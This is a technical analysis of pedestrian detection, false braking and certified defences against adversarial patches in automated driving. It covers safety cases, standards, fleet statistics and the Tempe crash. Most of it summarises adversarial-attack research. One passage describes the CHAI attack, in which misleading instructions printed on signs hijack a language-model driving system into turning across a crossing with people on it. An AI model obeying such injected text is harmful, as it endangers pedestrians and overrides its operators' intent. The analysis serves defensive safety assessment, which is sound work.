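SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system with a complete published safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe how they built SMIRK and tested it in a simulator. The conditions are easy, with a rural road in clear daylight, at most one pedestrian, no other traffic and a top speed of 70 km/h.

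When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a "safety cage" checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The cage uses an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs images well only if they resemble the data it was trained on. If that part of the image passes the check, the car brakes as hard as it can.

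The table compares the main requirements with the results on separate verification images.

| Measure | Required | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

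The 93% comes from *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), which sets out a method for arguing that a learned component is safe. AMLAS gives the example of a requirement that a component identify any person in a defined area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93", but does not derive the number. Borg and colleagues adopted it after checking that it suited SMIRK, first in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. They took the ideas for the miss and false-positive limits from other research. None of the limits came from a crash rate, so they are weak evidence of how many misses automated driving can tolerate.

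The AMLAS guidance warns against relying on a single measure, because a system can meet it and still behave in unintended ways. It adds that developers usually cannot measure risk directly from a model, so they have to translate it into something they can measure. Another of its examples requires that a pedestrian's box be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. ObjectSeeker's standard certificate could not support that requirement, because a box around the entire image also satisfies the certificate.

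Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, but with the safety cage it failed on 2.3% of five-frame sequences, and the written requirement allows only 1%. The result passes only under the 3% limit used in the results table. The table's first row understates the detector's performance because it divides by all images, including those without a pedestrian. Of the pedestrians within 80 metres, the detector found 99.9% without the cage and 98.0% with it.

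The safety cage was necessary because the detector alone produced twice as many false positives as the limit allowed. Within 80 metres, the cage cut false positives from 330 to 23 but increased misses from 210 to 2,972. Most of the new misses were of male figures. Across all distances, misses of male figures rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses of female figures rose only from 74 to 87. So even when the overall miss rate is a few percent, most of the misses can be of one group of people. Miss rates were also high for partly hidden pedestrians, at 16% without the cage and 22% with it.

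These errors did not cause collisions in the system tests. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 to 20 metres ahead of the car.

Borg and colleagues also relied on a driver in their safety argument. They rated a missed pedestrian as potentially fatal but highly controllable, since the driver can still brake. A driverless car lacks that backup, so a 7% limit on misses cannot be applied to it directly.

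The losses from certified defences look small against SMIRK's limits. If a defence added 0.3 percentage points to the detector's 0.18% miss rate, the result would still be far below the 7% limit. But there would be about 2.7 times as many misses as before, whereas the same loss at 80% recall would increase misses by only 1.5%. A fixed loss matters more for a better detector, although a better detector might also lose less.

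The five-frame requirement is harder for DetectorGuard to meet because it outputs no boxes during a false alert. Its 2021 false alert rate on KITTI was 1.7%. If alerts were independent from frame to frame, about 0.3% of five-frame sequences would contain two or more alerts, well within SMIRK's 1% limit. If the same alerts came in runs of ten frames, about 2% of sequences would, above the limit.

### Standards and vehicle rules

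The main standards and rules for automated driving contain few numbers, and none of them is a limit on the share of pedestrians that a detector may miss.

| Standard or rule | What it covers | Relevant number |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018 edition) | faults in a car's electronics and software | fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures an hour at the highest safety level |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | hazards from a system that works as designed but is not good enough | none; developers set their own acceptance criteria |
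| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI components in road vehicles | none |
| UL 4600 (2023 edition) | safety cases for vehicles that drive themselves | none; developers choose and justify their own measures |
| UN Regulation 157 | automated lane keeping | pass-or-fail manoeuvres |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | approval of fully automated vehicles | an indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths an hour for the whole vehicle |

The ISO 26262 number does not apply to an ordinary missed detection. A neural network can fail to recognise a pedestrian even when every chip is working and the code has no bugs, and the standard does not count that as a component failure. ISO 21448 covers these cases. It requires developers to identify conditions that could cause dangerous behaviour, test for known and unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk is reasonable. Borg and colleagues point out that each organisation must decide for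 itself how to collect the evidence and how to argue that it is sufficient. The standard also excludes deliberate attacks, so they left security out of SMIRK's safety case.

UN Regulation 157 is more concrete about pedestrians. Its original version, for speeds up to 60 km/h, requires the system to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of the car at up to 5 km/h. Passing such a test shows that the car can detect a pedestrian, but a few runs cannot distinguish a detector that misses one person in 1,000 from one that misses one in a million. The UN's forum for vehicle rules has prepared a broader regulation for automated driving systems, with adoption planned for 2026. The drafts rely on a safety case, tests and audits of the manufacturer's safety management, and do not include a perception error rate.

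The EU's figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths an hour is the closest of these to a crash budget. It is about a third of the US rate for human drivers at 30 mph and a hundred times higher than the target of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. The figure is only indicative, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. A manufacturer that adopts it still has to decide how much of the risk to assign to the camera, as in the budget above.

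Regulators have reasons not to set a maximum miss rate in law. A 1% miss rate could be dangerous for a camera working alone but harmless for one with good backup, and the measured rate depends on which objects the test includes. But this means no regulator has decided whether losing 0.3 points of clean accuracy is acceptable, so a manufacturer that fits a certified defence has to justify the loss itself.

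### Driverless fleets and proof by mileage

Cars that already drive without a human are the most direct evidence of how safe a complete system can be. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its figures are for surface streets, and the human benchmark is adjusted to the places where its cars drive.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
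| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |

The first row amounts to about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. Chance alone could not plausibly explain so large a gap, even with so few crashes. Waymo did the analysis itself, but outsiders can check the counts because they come from crash reports that Waymo must file with the government. The results cover one company's cars in cities with little snow.

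Waymo reports seven pedestrian crashes with injuries where the benchmark predicts 93. Even if missed detections had caused all seven, they would have caused only one such crash in about 39 million miles.

The same figures give almost no information about the detector. Suppose Waymo's cars had ten million encounters in which they would have hit a pedestrian if they had not reacted. A camera detector that missed one person in 1,000 would miss 10,000 people. Seven would be injured if other sensors, the planner or the pedestrians themselves prevented all but seven of the resulting collisions. A detector that missed one person in ten would miss a million people, but there would still be seven injuries if all but seven of those encounters ended safely. A manufacturer whose cars have fewer sensors therefore could not infer from Waymo's record that its own camera detector can safely miss as many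 people as Waymo's.

Deaths are too rare for even this fleet to measure well. If a car's true death rate is r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without a death is about e^(−rm). A fleet must therefore drive about 272 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no worse than the US average of 1.10 per 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated 275 million miles in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using a rate of 1.09. If one person dies, the required distance rises to about 430 million miles.

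Waymo's total mileage has almost reached the lower of these distances. But the test requires a record without deaths, and the national average is not the right benchmark for city streets. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car averaging one accident every N hours has at least a 13.5% chance of driving N hours without one. For rare accidents the chance is about 37%, so an inadequate car can easily pass a test of that length. For the 10⁻⁹ target, N is a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph. They add that any change to the planning software would require restarting the test, because the change may have introduced a new failure.

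The same problem arises when a manufacturer adds a certified defence. The miles its cars have already driven are evidence about the old detector, and new miles could reveal a large increase in crashes but not a small one. Suppose a defence raised the rate of injury crashes by 1.5% from a rate like Waymo's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, a fleet with the defence and a fleet without it would each have to drive about 100 billion miles, nearly 400 times the distance Waymo has driven.

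A more practical comparison would be to run the defended and undefended detectors on the same recorded drives and examine only the moments when their outputs differ. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that engineers can validate sensing offline, because a car's own driving has little effect on its sensor data. A manufacturer could use this comparison to check whether the defence causes lasting misses of people in the car's path, and whether radar or lidar detected those people.

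## How many false alarms can automated driving tolerate?

A car that brakes for something that isn't there mainly endangers the people behind it. If this happens often, its driver may stop trusting the system or switch it off. To reduce these false alarms, engineers may make the car wait for more evidence before it brakes, but this also delays braking for real people.

### When needless braking causes a crash

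Suppose a car loses speed Δv while braking for nothing, and the driver behind brakes in the same way after a reaction time τ. The gap between them shrinks by

Δv · τ

and they collide if this is more than the original gap. At 65 mph, a driver one second behind has a gap of 29 metres. If the car in front loses 15 mph and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by 10 metres and nobody gets hurt. If the car in front stops completely, the gap would have to shrink by 44 metres, so the driver behind must brake harder or swerve to avoid a crash.

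*Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), from the US regulator NHTSA, closed a four-year investigation into Tesla cars slowing for no visible reason while cruise control or a more advanced driver-assistance system was on. The investigation covered 695,000 cars. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speeds, often on sunny roads with shadows. Most pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA found no crashes or injuries among about 25,900 reports.

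Honda's cases involved automatic emergency braking, which is meant to brake hard. Carrier Management (2024) reported 2,876 complaints about Accords and CR-Vs, with 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents. At least 46 of the injury incidents therefore happened without a reported crash, perhaps because the braking itself hurt people in the car.

| Vehicles | Number of vehicles | Reports | Crashes | Latest known status |
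|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | closed June 2026 |
| Honda Accord and CR-V | about 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | upgraded to an engineering analysis, April 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | upgraded to an engineering analysis, 2025 |

The third row comes from NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, which also lists eight injuries. Honda suggested that some of these owners had misunderstood the system, according to *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002*. NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can demand a recall.

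False braking can do more harm in a heavy truck. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, an opinion piece in a truckers' magazine, describes how false braking on a snowy Michigan highway made a truck jackknife. A separate NHTSA investigation of Freightliner trucks began in 2023 with 18 complaints and was still open in November 2026, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. Some of those trucks came to a complete stop in their lane.

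Driverless fleets have had similar trouble. NHTSA investigated Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in 2024 after motorcyclists ran into the back of two test cars that had braked suddenly. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles the next year to correct the software. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, recalled about 1,200 vehicles in 2024 after an investigation that covered hard braking.

The Tesla result is the most reassuring of these, but it depended partly on drivers who could press the accelerator. A driverless car has to determine on its own that the road is clear. Tesla's data also partly coincided with its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone, which suggests that a second type of sensor had been preventing some false alarms.

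Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla updated its software in early 2022, but complaints also rose and fell with news coverage, so the actual improvement may be smaller than the decline in reports. NHTSA closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard" but said that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists.

### A budget for needless braking

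Complaints do not give an hourly rate of needless braking because most drivers never file one. As a rough guide, 695,000 cars each driven for 300 hours a year over four years would total about 830 million hours, which works out to one report every 32,000 hours. If owners reported one event in 100, the cars braked needlessly about once every 320 hours. The rate with driver assistance switched on would be higher, since the total includes hours driven without it.

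Such rates can be compared with a limit derived from injuries. Waymo's human benchmark is one injury crash in about 8,800 hours. If the target is a tenth of that rate and needless braking may account for a tenth of the remaining injuries, as in the budget for missed detections, the limit is one injury from needless braking in about 880,000 hours.

The next step is to estimate the chance that one needless braking injures somebody, and the complaint files suggest a very wide range. None of the 25,900 Tesla reports involved an injury, so a chance above about one in 8,600 is unlikely for braking of that kind. One in 31 Honda reports involved an injury, but that rate is surely too high for emergency braking in general, because people are more likely to report an event that hurt them.

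| Type of needless braking | Assumed chance of injury per event | Limit on needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Partial, with a driver who can override it | 1 in 8,600 | once in about 100 hours |
| Intermediate assumption | 1 in 1,000 | once in 880 hours |
| Hard, as in the Honda reports | 1 in 31 | once in 28,000 hours |

At DetectorGuard's 0.2% false alert rate, a car that acts only after three alerts in a row meets the intermediate limit if errors are independent from frame to frame. But if each alert has even a 10% chance of recurring in the next frame, the car's false alarm rate is more than 500 times that limit. Measuring how long false alerts last is therefore more urgent than lowering the alert rate by another 0.1 percentage points.

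The same limit applies to ObjectSeeker's extra boxes if they make the car brake. AP doesn't measure how many of them lie on an empty lane ahead, so there is no comparable figure for ObjectSeeker.

### The tests in law

The US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, includes two tests for false activation. Its text, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, describes both:

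- The car drives towards a steel plate, 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick, lying flat in its lane. Road crews use such plates to cover trenches.
- The car drives between two stationary test vehicles, one on each side of its path and 4.5 metres apart.

Both tests take place at 80 km/h in daylight, with and without the driver braking. The car fails if automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more, about 2.5 m/s², to the peak deceleration that the driver's braking alone would produce. A false warning alone is not a failure.

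Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, wanted a limit of zero. In its explanation of the rule, NHTSA replied that very light braking is hard to distinguish from wind or engine drag and is unlikely to cause a crash. The limit still allows braking that a passenger would notice. A car that loses 10 mph evenly over three seconds decelerates at 0.15 g and would pass, although the milder Tesla complaints describe similar braking. A car that loses 20 mph in one second decelerates at about 0.9 g and would fail.

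The European-style rule, UN Regulation 152, has no numerical rate either. According to its original introduction, reproduced by MarkLines, false braking should not be so frequent that drivers want to switch the system off, and approval tests cannot cover all traffic conditions. A later amendment, also reproduced by MarkLines, requires manufacturers to minimise false warnings and to avoid emergency braking where there is no risk of an imminent collision. They must demonstrate this in an assessment that includes a list of scenarios.

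Those scenarios have changed. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the first set came from the rule for heavy highway vehicles, and nobody had checked that it suited cars in towns. Japan objected to this and to a ban on any warning when no collision was imminent. Regulators later adopted a revised set, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2020). The regulation's scenarios include curved roads and turns. NHTSA agreed that these were relevant but did not add them to its own standard.

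Passing these tests is very weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate per hour. The US tests have two scenarios, each run with and without driver braking. Each run covers the last five seconds of an approach, so the four runs total about 20 seconds of driving. A car that braked needlessly nine times an hour at random moments would pass all four 95% of the time. A car would have to drive about 2,600 hours without braking needlessly to show, with 95% confidence, that it does so less than once every 880 hours on average.

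Real errors are not random, so the choice of test scenario matters even more. The two US tests take place on a dry track, away from bridges and overhead signs, with no other objects within 7.4 metres of the car's path. Tesla drivers complained about false alarms from shadows, and truckers about false alarms from overpass shadows and guardrails on bends. A car could pass both US tests every time and still brake at the same overpass every morning. NHTSA calls the tests only a baseline.

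NHTSA considered requiring cars to record any automatic braking that cut speed by more than 20 km/h. Such records could have supplied a false-alarm rate from real driving, but the standard does not require them.

### Does better braking mean more false braking?

The rest of the US standard requires a car to stop without touching a vehicle or pedestrian dummy ahead. Several manufacturers told NHTSA that this would increase false alarms by forcing the car to brake earlier. To stop from speed v with deceleration a, a car must begin braking when the time to impact is

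v / (2a)

To stop before hitting a stationary object, a car decelerating at 8 m/s² must start braking when the time to collision is 0.9 seconds at 50 km/h, or 1.4 seconds at 80 km/h. A faster car must therefore decide when the object is farther away, and may brake while the driver could still steer around it. Honda said current systems would have to intervene with much less reliable recognition.

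NHTSA replied that well-designed systems should not brake falsely. It had tested six cars from the 2023 model year. One avoided the vehicle ahead at least once in every required condition, but in only two of five runs in the hardest condition. The test shows that current technology can sometimes meet the standard's requirements, but not that it can do so reliably and with few false alarms.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031 (CollisionWeek, *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline*, 2026). Its preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown problems at high speeds and in low light. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* adds that the agency is open to evidence about the risks of unexpected braking.

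The main US carmakers' association sued to block the standard in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the next month, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. A Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* quotes the association's head warning that the standard would make cars brake unpredictably. Carmakers have a commercial interest in a weaker standard. Neither side has published a rate of false braking for cars that meet the current one.

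UN Regulation 152 is also under review. Its current series of amendments took effect in September 2021. In January 2026, the responsible working party approved a German and Japanese proposal for a group to revise the regulation (GlobalAutoRegs, *AEBS*, 2026). France had submitted a paper on false activation four months earlier. Another 2026 proposal would add special provisions for vehicles with automated driving systems (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R152*).

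### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking into the car's path.

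The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second at this point, because engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During this "action suppression", the system held back its planned braking while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator, who was looking at a phone, time to take over.

When that one second ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The system was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision, and by then hard braking could not. It sounded a warning and began to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

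When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph. If the brakes had reached full force at once, braking at 7 m/s² would not have stopped the car in time but would have cut its speed at impact to about 17 mph. The delay was therefore only part of the failure. The system had already lost more than four seconds because it could not follow her movement.

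Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Volvo, which built the car, later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking switched on. The braking prevented the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. So an emergency braking system already on sale, which didn't have Uber's one-second delay, might have saved Herzberg.

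The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. Uber removed the one-second delay after the crash.

A filter that waits for three DetectorGuard alerts involves the same trade-off, but it adds a delay of only 0.2 seconds at ten frames a second. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h can brake at 7 m/s² and a pedestrian appears 20 metres ahead. The car stops in time with a 0.2-second delay, but it hits the pedestrian at about 11 km/h if the delay is half a second and at about 37 km/h if it is a full second. A short filter can be worth its delay, but lengthening it to remove persistent false alarms soon becomes dangerous.

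### Handing control to the driver

Xiang and Mittal suggest that a car could return control to its driver after a DetectorGuard alert. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), by Bo Zhang and colleagues, combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond to a takeover request. A car travels 38 metres in that time at 50 km/h and 75 metres at 100 km/h. If a patch has hidden a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, the car must start braking before the average driver takes over.

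Some drivers also respond much more slowly than average. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) found that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, normally gives a driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. This allowance suits a planned handover, such as at the end of a motorway, much better than an encounter with a hidden person.

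Keeping the driver attentive does not fully solve the problem. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable driver-assistance system on a test track. At the end of the drive, the system failed to react to a stationary car or a large bag in the vehicle's path. Twenty-one people crashed, even though they were looking at the object. Some had assumed the car would deal with it.

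Repeated false alerts make people less likely to respond promptly. James Bliss and colleagues (1995) gave people alarms of varying reliability while they worked on another task. About nine in ten participants matched how often they responded to how often the alarms were true. A review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), found that warning systems less than about 70% reliable were generally worse than none. If attacks are rare, almost all DetectorGuard alerts will be false.

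John Lee and Monica Lees (2007) found that collision warnings with no visible cause reduced drivers' trust and compliance much more than unnecessary warnings whose cause drivers could understand. A driver who sees a cyclist after a DetectorGuard alert may therefore find the alert useful, but alerts caused by background, which are probably more common on road images, would reduce trust.

Even the estimated nine alarms an hour, for a 0.2% alert rate when half of the alerts recur, would mean a handover about every seven minutes. Someone who must be ready to take over that often is supervising the car and cannot safely read or sleep. Handover is therefore a plausible response only if alarms are much rarer and the car brakes while it waits for the driver.

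### What a driverless car could do instead

A driverless car could pull over after every alert, but this would be impractical at the measured rates. A remote operator could help once the car has stopped, but would need time to understand the scene and would be no faster in an emergency than a driver in the car.

Braking gently while checking an alert is more promising. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h and needs one second to decide whether the alert is real. If it keeps its speed during that second and then brakes at 7 m/s², it needs about 28 metres to stop. If it brakes at 2.4 m/s² while it checks, just below the US limit for false activation, and then at 7 m/s², it needs about 22 metres. If it brakes at 7 m/s² immediately, it needs about 14 metres.

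If the alert is false, the gentle response slows the car by about 9 km/h, and the gap to a driver behind who reacts after 1.5 seconds shrinks by less than four metres. Needless gentle braking could happen more often than needless hard braking without causing more injuries. But at 72 alerts an hour, the unfiltered rate at 0.2%, the car would brake gently every 50 seconds, which few passengers would accept.

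The car could also check each alert with radar or lidar. DetectorGuard would first have to output the unexplained cluster's position, which is already in its objectness map, and keep the boxes on everything else. The car could then brake hard only if another sensor found something in the same place.

This check would remove many false alarms, since a printed patch or a misread bush in the camera image does not appear in a lidar scan as a solid obstacle on the road. But if lidar clearly detects a pedestrian, the car can brake without DetectorGuard. The alert is most useful when the lidar evidence is too weak to justify braking on its own, such as a few scattered points from a distant person. The car could then accept weaker lidar evidence in that one place without becoming more sensitive to false objects elsewhere. A car that relies on cameras alone cannot make this check, so it must either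 brake on the alert or wait for more frames.

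## Is protection against patches worth its cost on ordinary roads?

A certified defence can cause needless braking on any drive, but it prevents a crash only when someone has put a patch in view of the car's camera. Its value therefore depends on how often people do this and how often a fooled detector would lead to a crash.

### Attacks so far

There appears to be no documented case of a malicious patch attack on a road vehicle as of early December 2026. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, has an entry on altered street signs, but the entry's source is an IEEE Spectrum article about a research demonstration, *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017). In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) looked for real attacks on all kinds of machine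 learning. Their eight case studies include a spam filter and an antivirus product, but no vehicle.

Researchers usually design a patch by computing gradients, which show how to change each pixel to weaken the detector's response. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Giovanni Apruzzese and co-workers could not identify any real attacker who does this. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about attacks on computer networks.

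The closest real case targeted surveillance cameras. In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen presented a 2009 Toyota Yaris wrapped in a pattern meant to stop software from recognising it as a car. Telecinco's *Crea un estampado para coches que lo hace invisible* (2026) reports that he tried 31.7 million patterns and drove the car through busy streets. He said his aim was privacy. According to Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, the public evidence consists of only one test on one camera, without an independent audit, and no single pattern fools all 11 vision models he tested.

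Swearingen's project also sells patterned hoodies and T-shirts, and its crowdfunding campaign raised more than $40,000. Someone wearing one to avoid surveillance might also be harder for a car to detect, so patterns that hide people from detectors could reach the streets without anyone intending harm. Apparently no one has published a test of this clothing on a car's detector. As with other patterned clothing, ObjectSeeker's guarantee would give the wearer little protection.

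Simple sabotage, by contrast, is common. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that Denver police believe one man egged Waymo's driverless cars about 30 times in three months, sometimes blocking them with traffic cones. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a man in San Francisco who trapped three passengers for six minutes by staying close to their car and punching its windows.

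### Does fooling the detector fool the car?

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sticker attacks on four recent car models from popular brands. Carmakers keep their software secret, so the team designed the stickers to fool public detectors, then tested whether they also fooled the cars. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public detector and car. In the other two, they hid a stop sign from the same car model in every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

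UC Irvine (2025) announced a study by stating that stickers can confuse self-driving vehicles, but the study tested ordinary cars with driver assistance, and most of the attacks failed. Failure on most cars does not mean that all cars are safe, since *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported consistent success against one commercial system.

The failures are weaker evidence than they look. The team ran each combination three times, and three failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. They also drove at only 5 mph and had to rebuild the attacks because the original code was not public. An attacker with a copy of a car's own software could probably do better.

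The low success rate may be partly because three of the four cars stored the signs they detected. A sign detected for as little as one second stayed in memory for at least a minute, until the car had passed its position. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker must work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the sticker works independently at each with a probability of 90%, it hides the sign for the whole approach only 35% of the time. Memory makes fake signs more effective, however. Under the same assumptions, a fake that works with a probability of just 10% at each moment enters the car's memory 65% of the time.

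Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how well detectors recognised attacked stop signs on a real road and fed the results into a simulated car. The best attack succeeded 71% of the time against its detector, YOLOv2. Yet none of the five attacks made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, because the detectors still recognised the sign often enough at close range, before the car had to brake.

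The 71% figure also overstates the attack's effect, because it averages over distances up to 45 metres and YOLOv2 could not detect even an unaltered stop sign from more than 20 metres away. By the same calculation, YOLOv2 missed the unaltered sign 66% of the time.

The team then designed attacks for the whole driving system, focusing on the distances that mattered for braking. These attacks raised the rate of stop-sign violations by around 70 percentage points. The earlier attacks therefore failed partly because nobody had designed them to affect a moving car, and a more careful attacker could succeed.

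### Attacks that a hiding certificate does not cover

Work from 2026 shows several ways to mislead a car without hiding anything from its detector. In *Illusion of Depth* (2026), Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues used repeating patterns to confuse stereo cameras, which judge distance by comparing two views. With one commercial camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a driving test, half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking. Even if ObjectSeeker drew a perfect box around the obstacle, the car would still misjudge its distance.

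The error can also occur without an attacker. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) gives the example of stripes on a fence. Fixing this fault could therefore prevent errors on ordinary drives too, which is a stronger reason to accept a defence's loss of clean accuracy than protection against attackers alone.

Some newer driving systems use language models that read text in the scene. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes an attack called CHAI, which places misleading instructions on signs. It succeeded 81.8% of the time against DriveLM, a research driving model, and more than 87% of the time on a small robot vehicle. In one example, DriveLM chose to turn left across a crossing with people on it. It had already recognised them, so a certificate guaranteeing their detection would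 not have helped. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, notes that the attack is not necessarily a danger to vehicles already on the road.

Other patches act directly on steering or on the planned path. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), patches shown on a phone screen turned the steering of a physical test vehicle by an average of 20.5 degrees left or 13.1 degrees right. The patches in *Off the Rails* (2026) had uneven effects on systems that plan a path directly from camera images. They lowered one system's driving score by at most 3.3%, although that system was highly vulnerable to digital attacks.

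A carmaker that protects its detectors against hiding attacks still has to deal with attackers who switch to another method, so the certificate is worth less even if hiding attacks become common.

### How common would attacks have to be?

A defence is worth having if the harm it prevents under attack exceeds the harm it causes the rest of the time. Take an encounter to be one meeting with a person or object that the car must react to. The break-even share of attacked encounters is then approximately

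a* = (f · h_f) / (s · h_m)

Here f is the number of needless interventions, such as braking, that the defence adds per encounter, and h_f is the average harm of each. s is the share of attacked objects that the defence saves from being missed, and h_m is the average harm of missing one. The approximation holds when attacks are rare.

Suppose the defence adds one needless intervention per 1,000 encounters, each such intervention does 1% as much harm as a missed object, and the defence keeps 10% of attacked objects from being missed. The defence then breaks even if one encounter in 10,000 is under attack (a* = 0.001 × 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.0001). The 10% is close to ObjectSeeker's measured certified recall on KITTI for patches on the object, but the other two figures are not based on measurements.

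The table changes one input at a time. The intervention rates come from the earlier estimates for DetectorGuard at a 0.2% false alert rate, with ten encounters an hour and a filter that waits for three alerts in a row. The harm ratios use the injury rates in the Tesla and Honda braking complaints and assume that every missed object causes one injury.

| Input changed | New value | Break-even share of encounters |
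|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001, 0.01 and 0.10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Needless interventions per encounter | 0.00003 (false alerts independent) | 1 in 330,000 |
| | 0.06 (10% recur in the next frame) | 1 in 170 |
| | 0.9 (50% recur) | 1 in 11 |
| Harm of an intervention relative to a miss | 1/8,600 (mild braking, driver can override) | 1 in 860,000 |
| | 1/31 (hard braking) | 1 in 3,100 |
| Share of attacked objects saved | 82% (ObjectSeeker, far-patch) | 1 in 82,000 |
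| | 0.7% (DetectorGuard, over-patch) | 1 in 700 |

The least certain input is how often the defence would make the car brake needlessly. This uncertainty changes the break-even share by a factor of 30,000, while doubling certified recall would only halve it. A road test could measure the rate of needless braking without any attacker.

The formula leaves out objects that the car misses on clean images because of the defence. Such a miss does as much harm as one under attack, so it counts in full. If the defence caused one extra lasting miss per 100,000 encounters, the break-even share would double to 1 in 5,000. If ObjectSeeker's loss of 0.3 points of AP on KITTI meant that the car never detected three people in every 1,000, the share would rise to about 3%, which is higher than any plausible level of attacks.

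Raff and colleagues published a similar model for classifiers. With equal costs for all errors, a robust model breaks even when

A · p = z

where A is the normal model's accuracy, p is the share of inputs under attack and z is the accuracy that robustness costs. If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust version may lose up to 0.95 points. The model assumes that every attack on the normal version succeeds and that the robust version does as well on attacked inputs as on clean ones. Certified detectors are nowhere near that, so they need more attacks, or a smaller clean loss, to break even.

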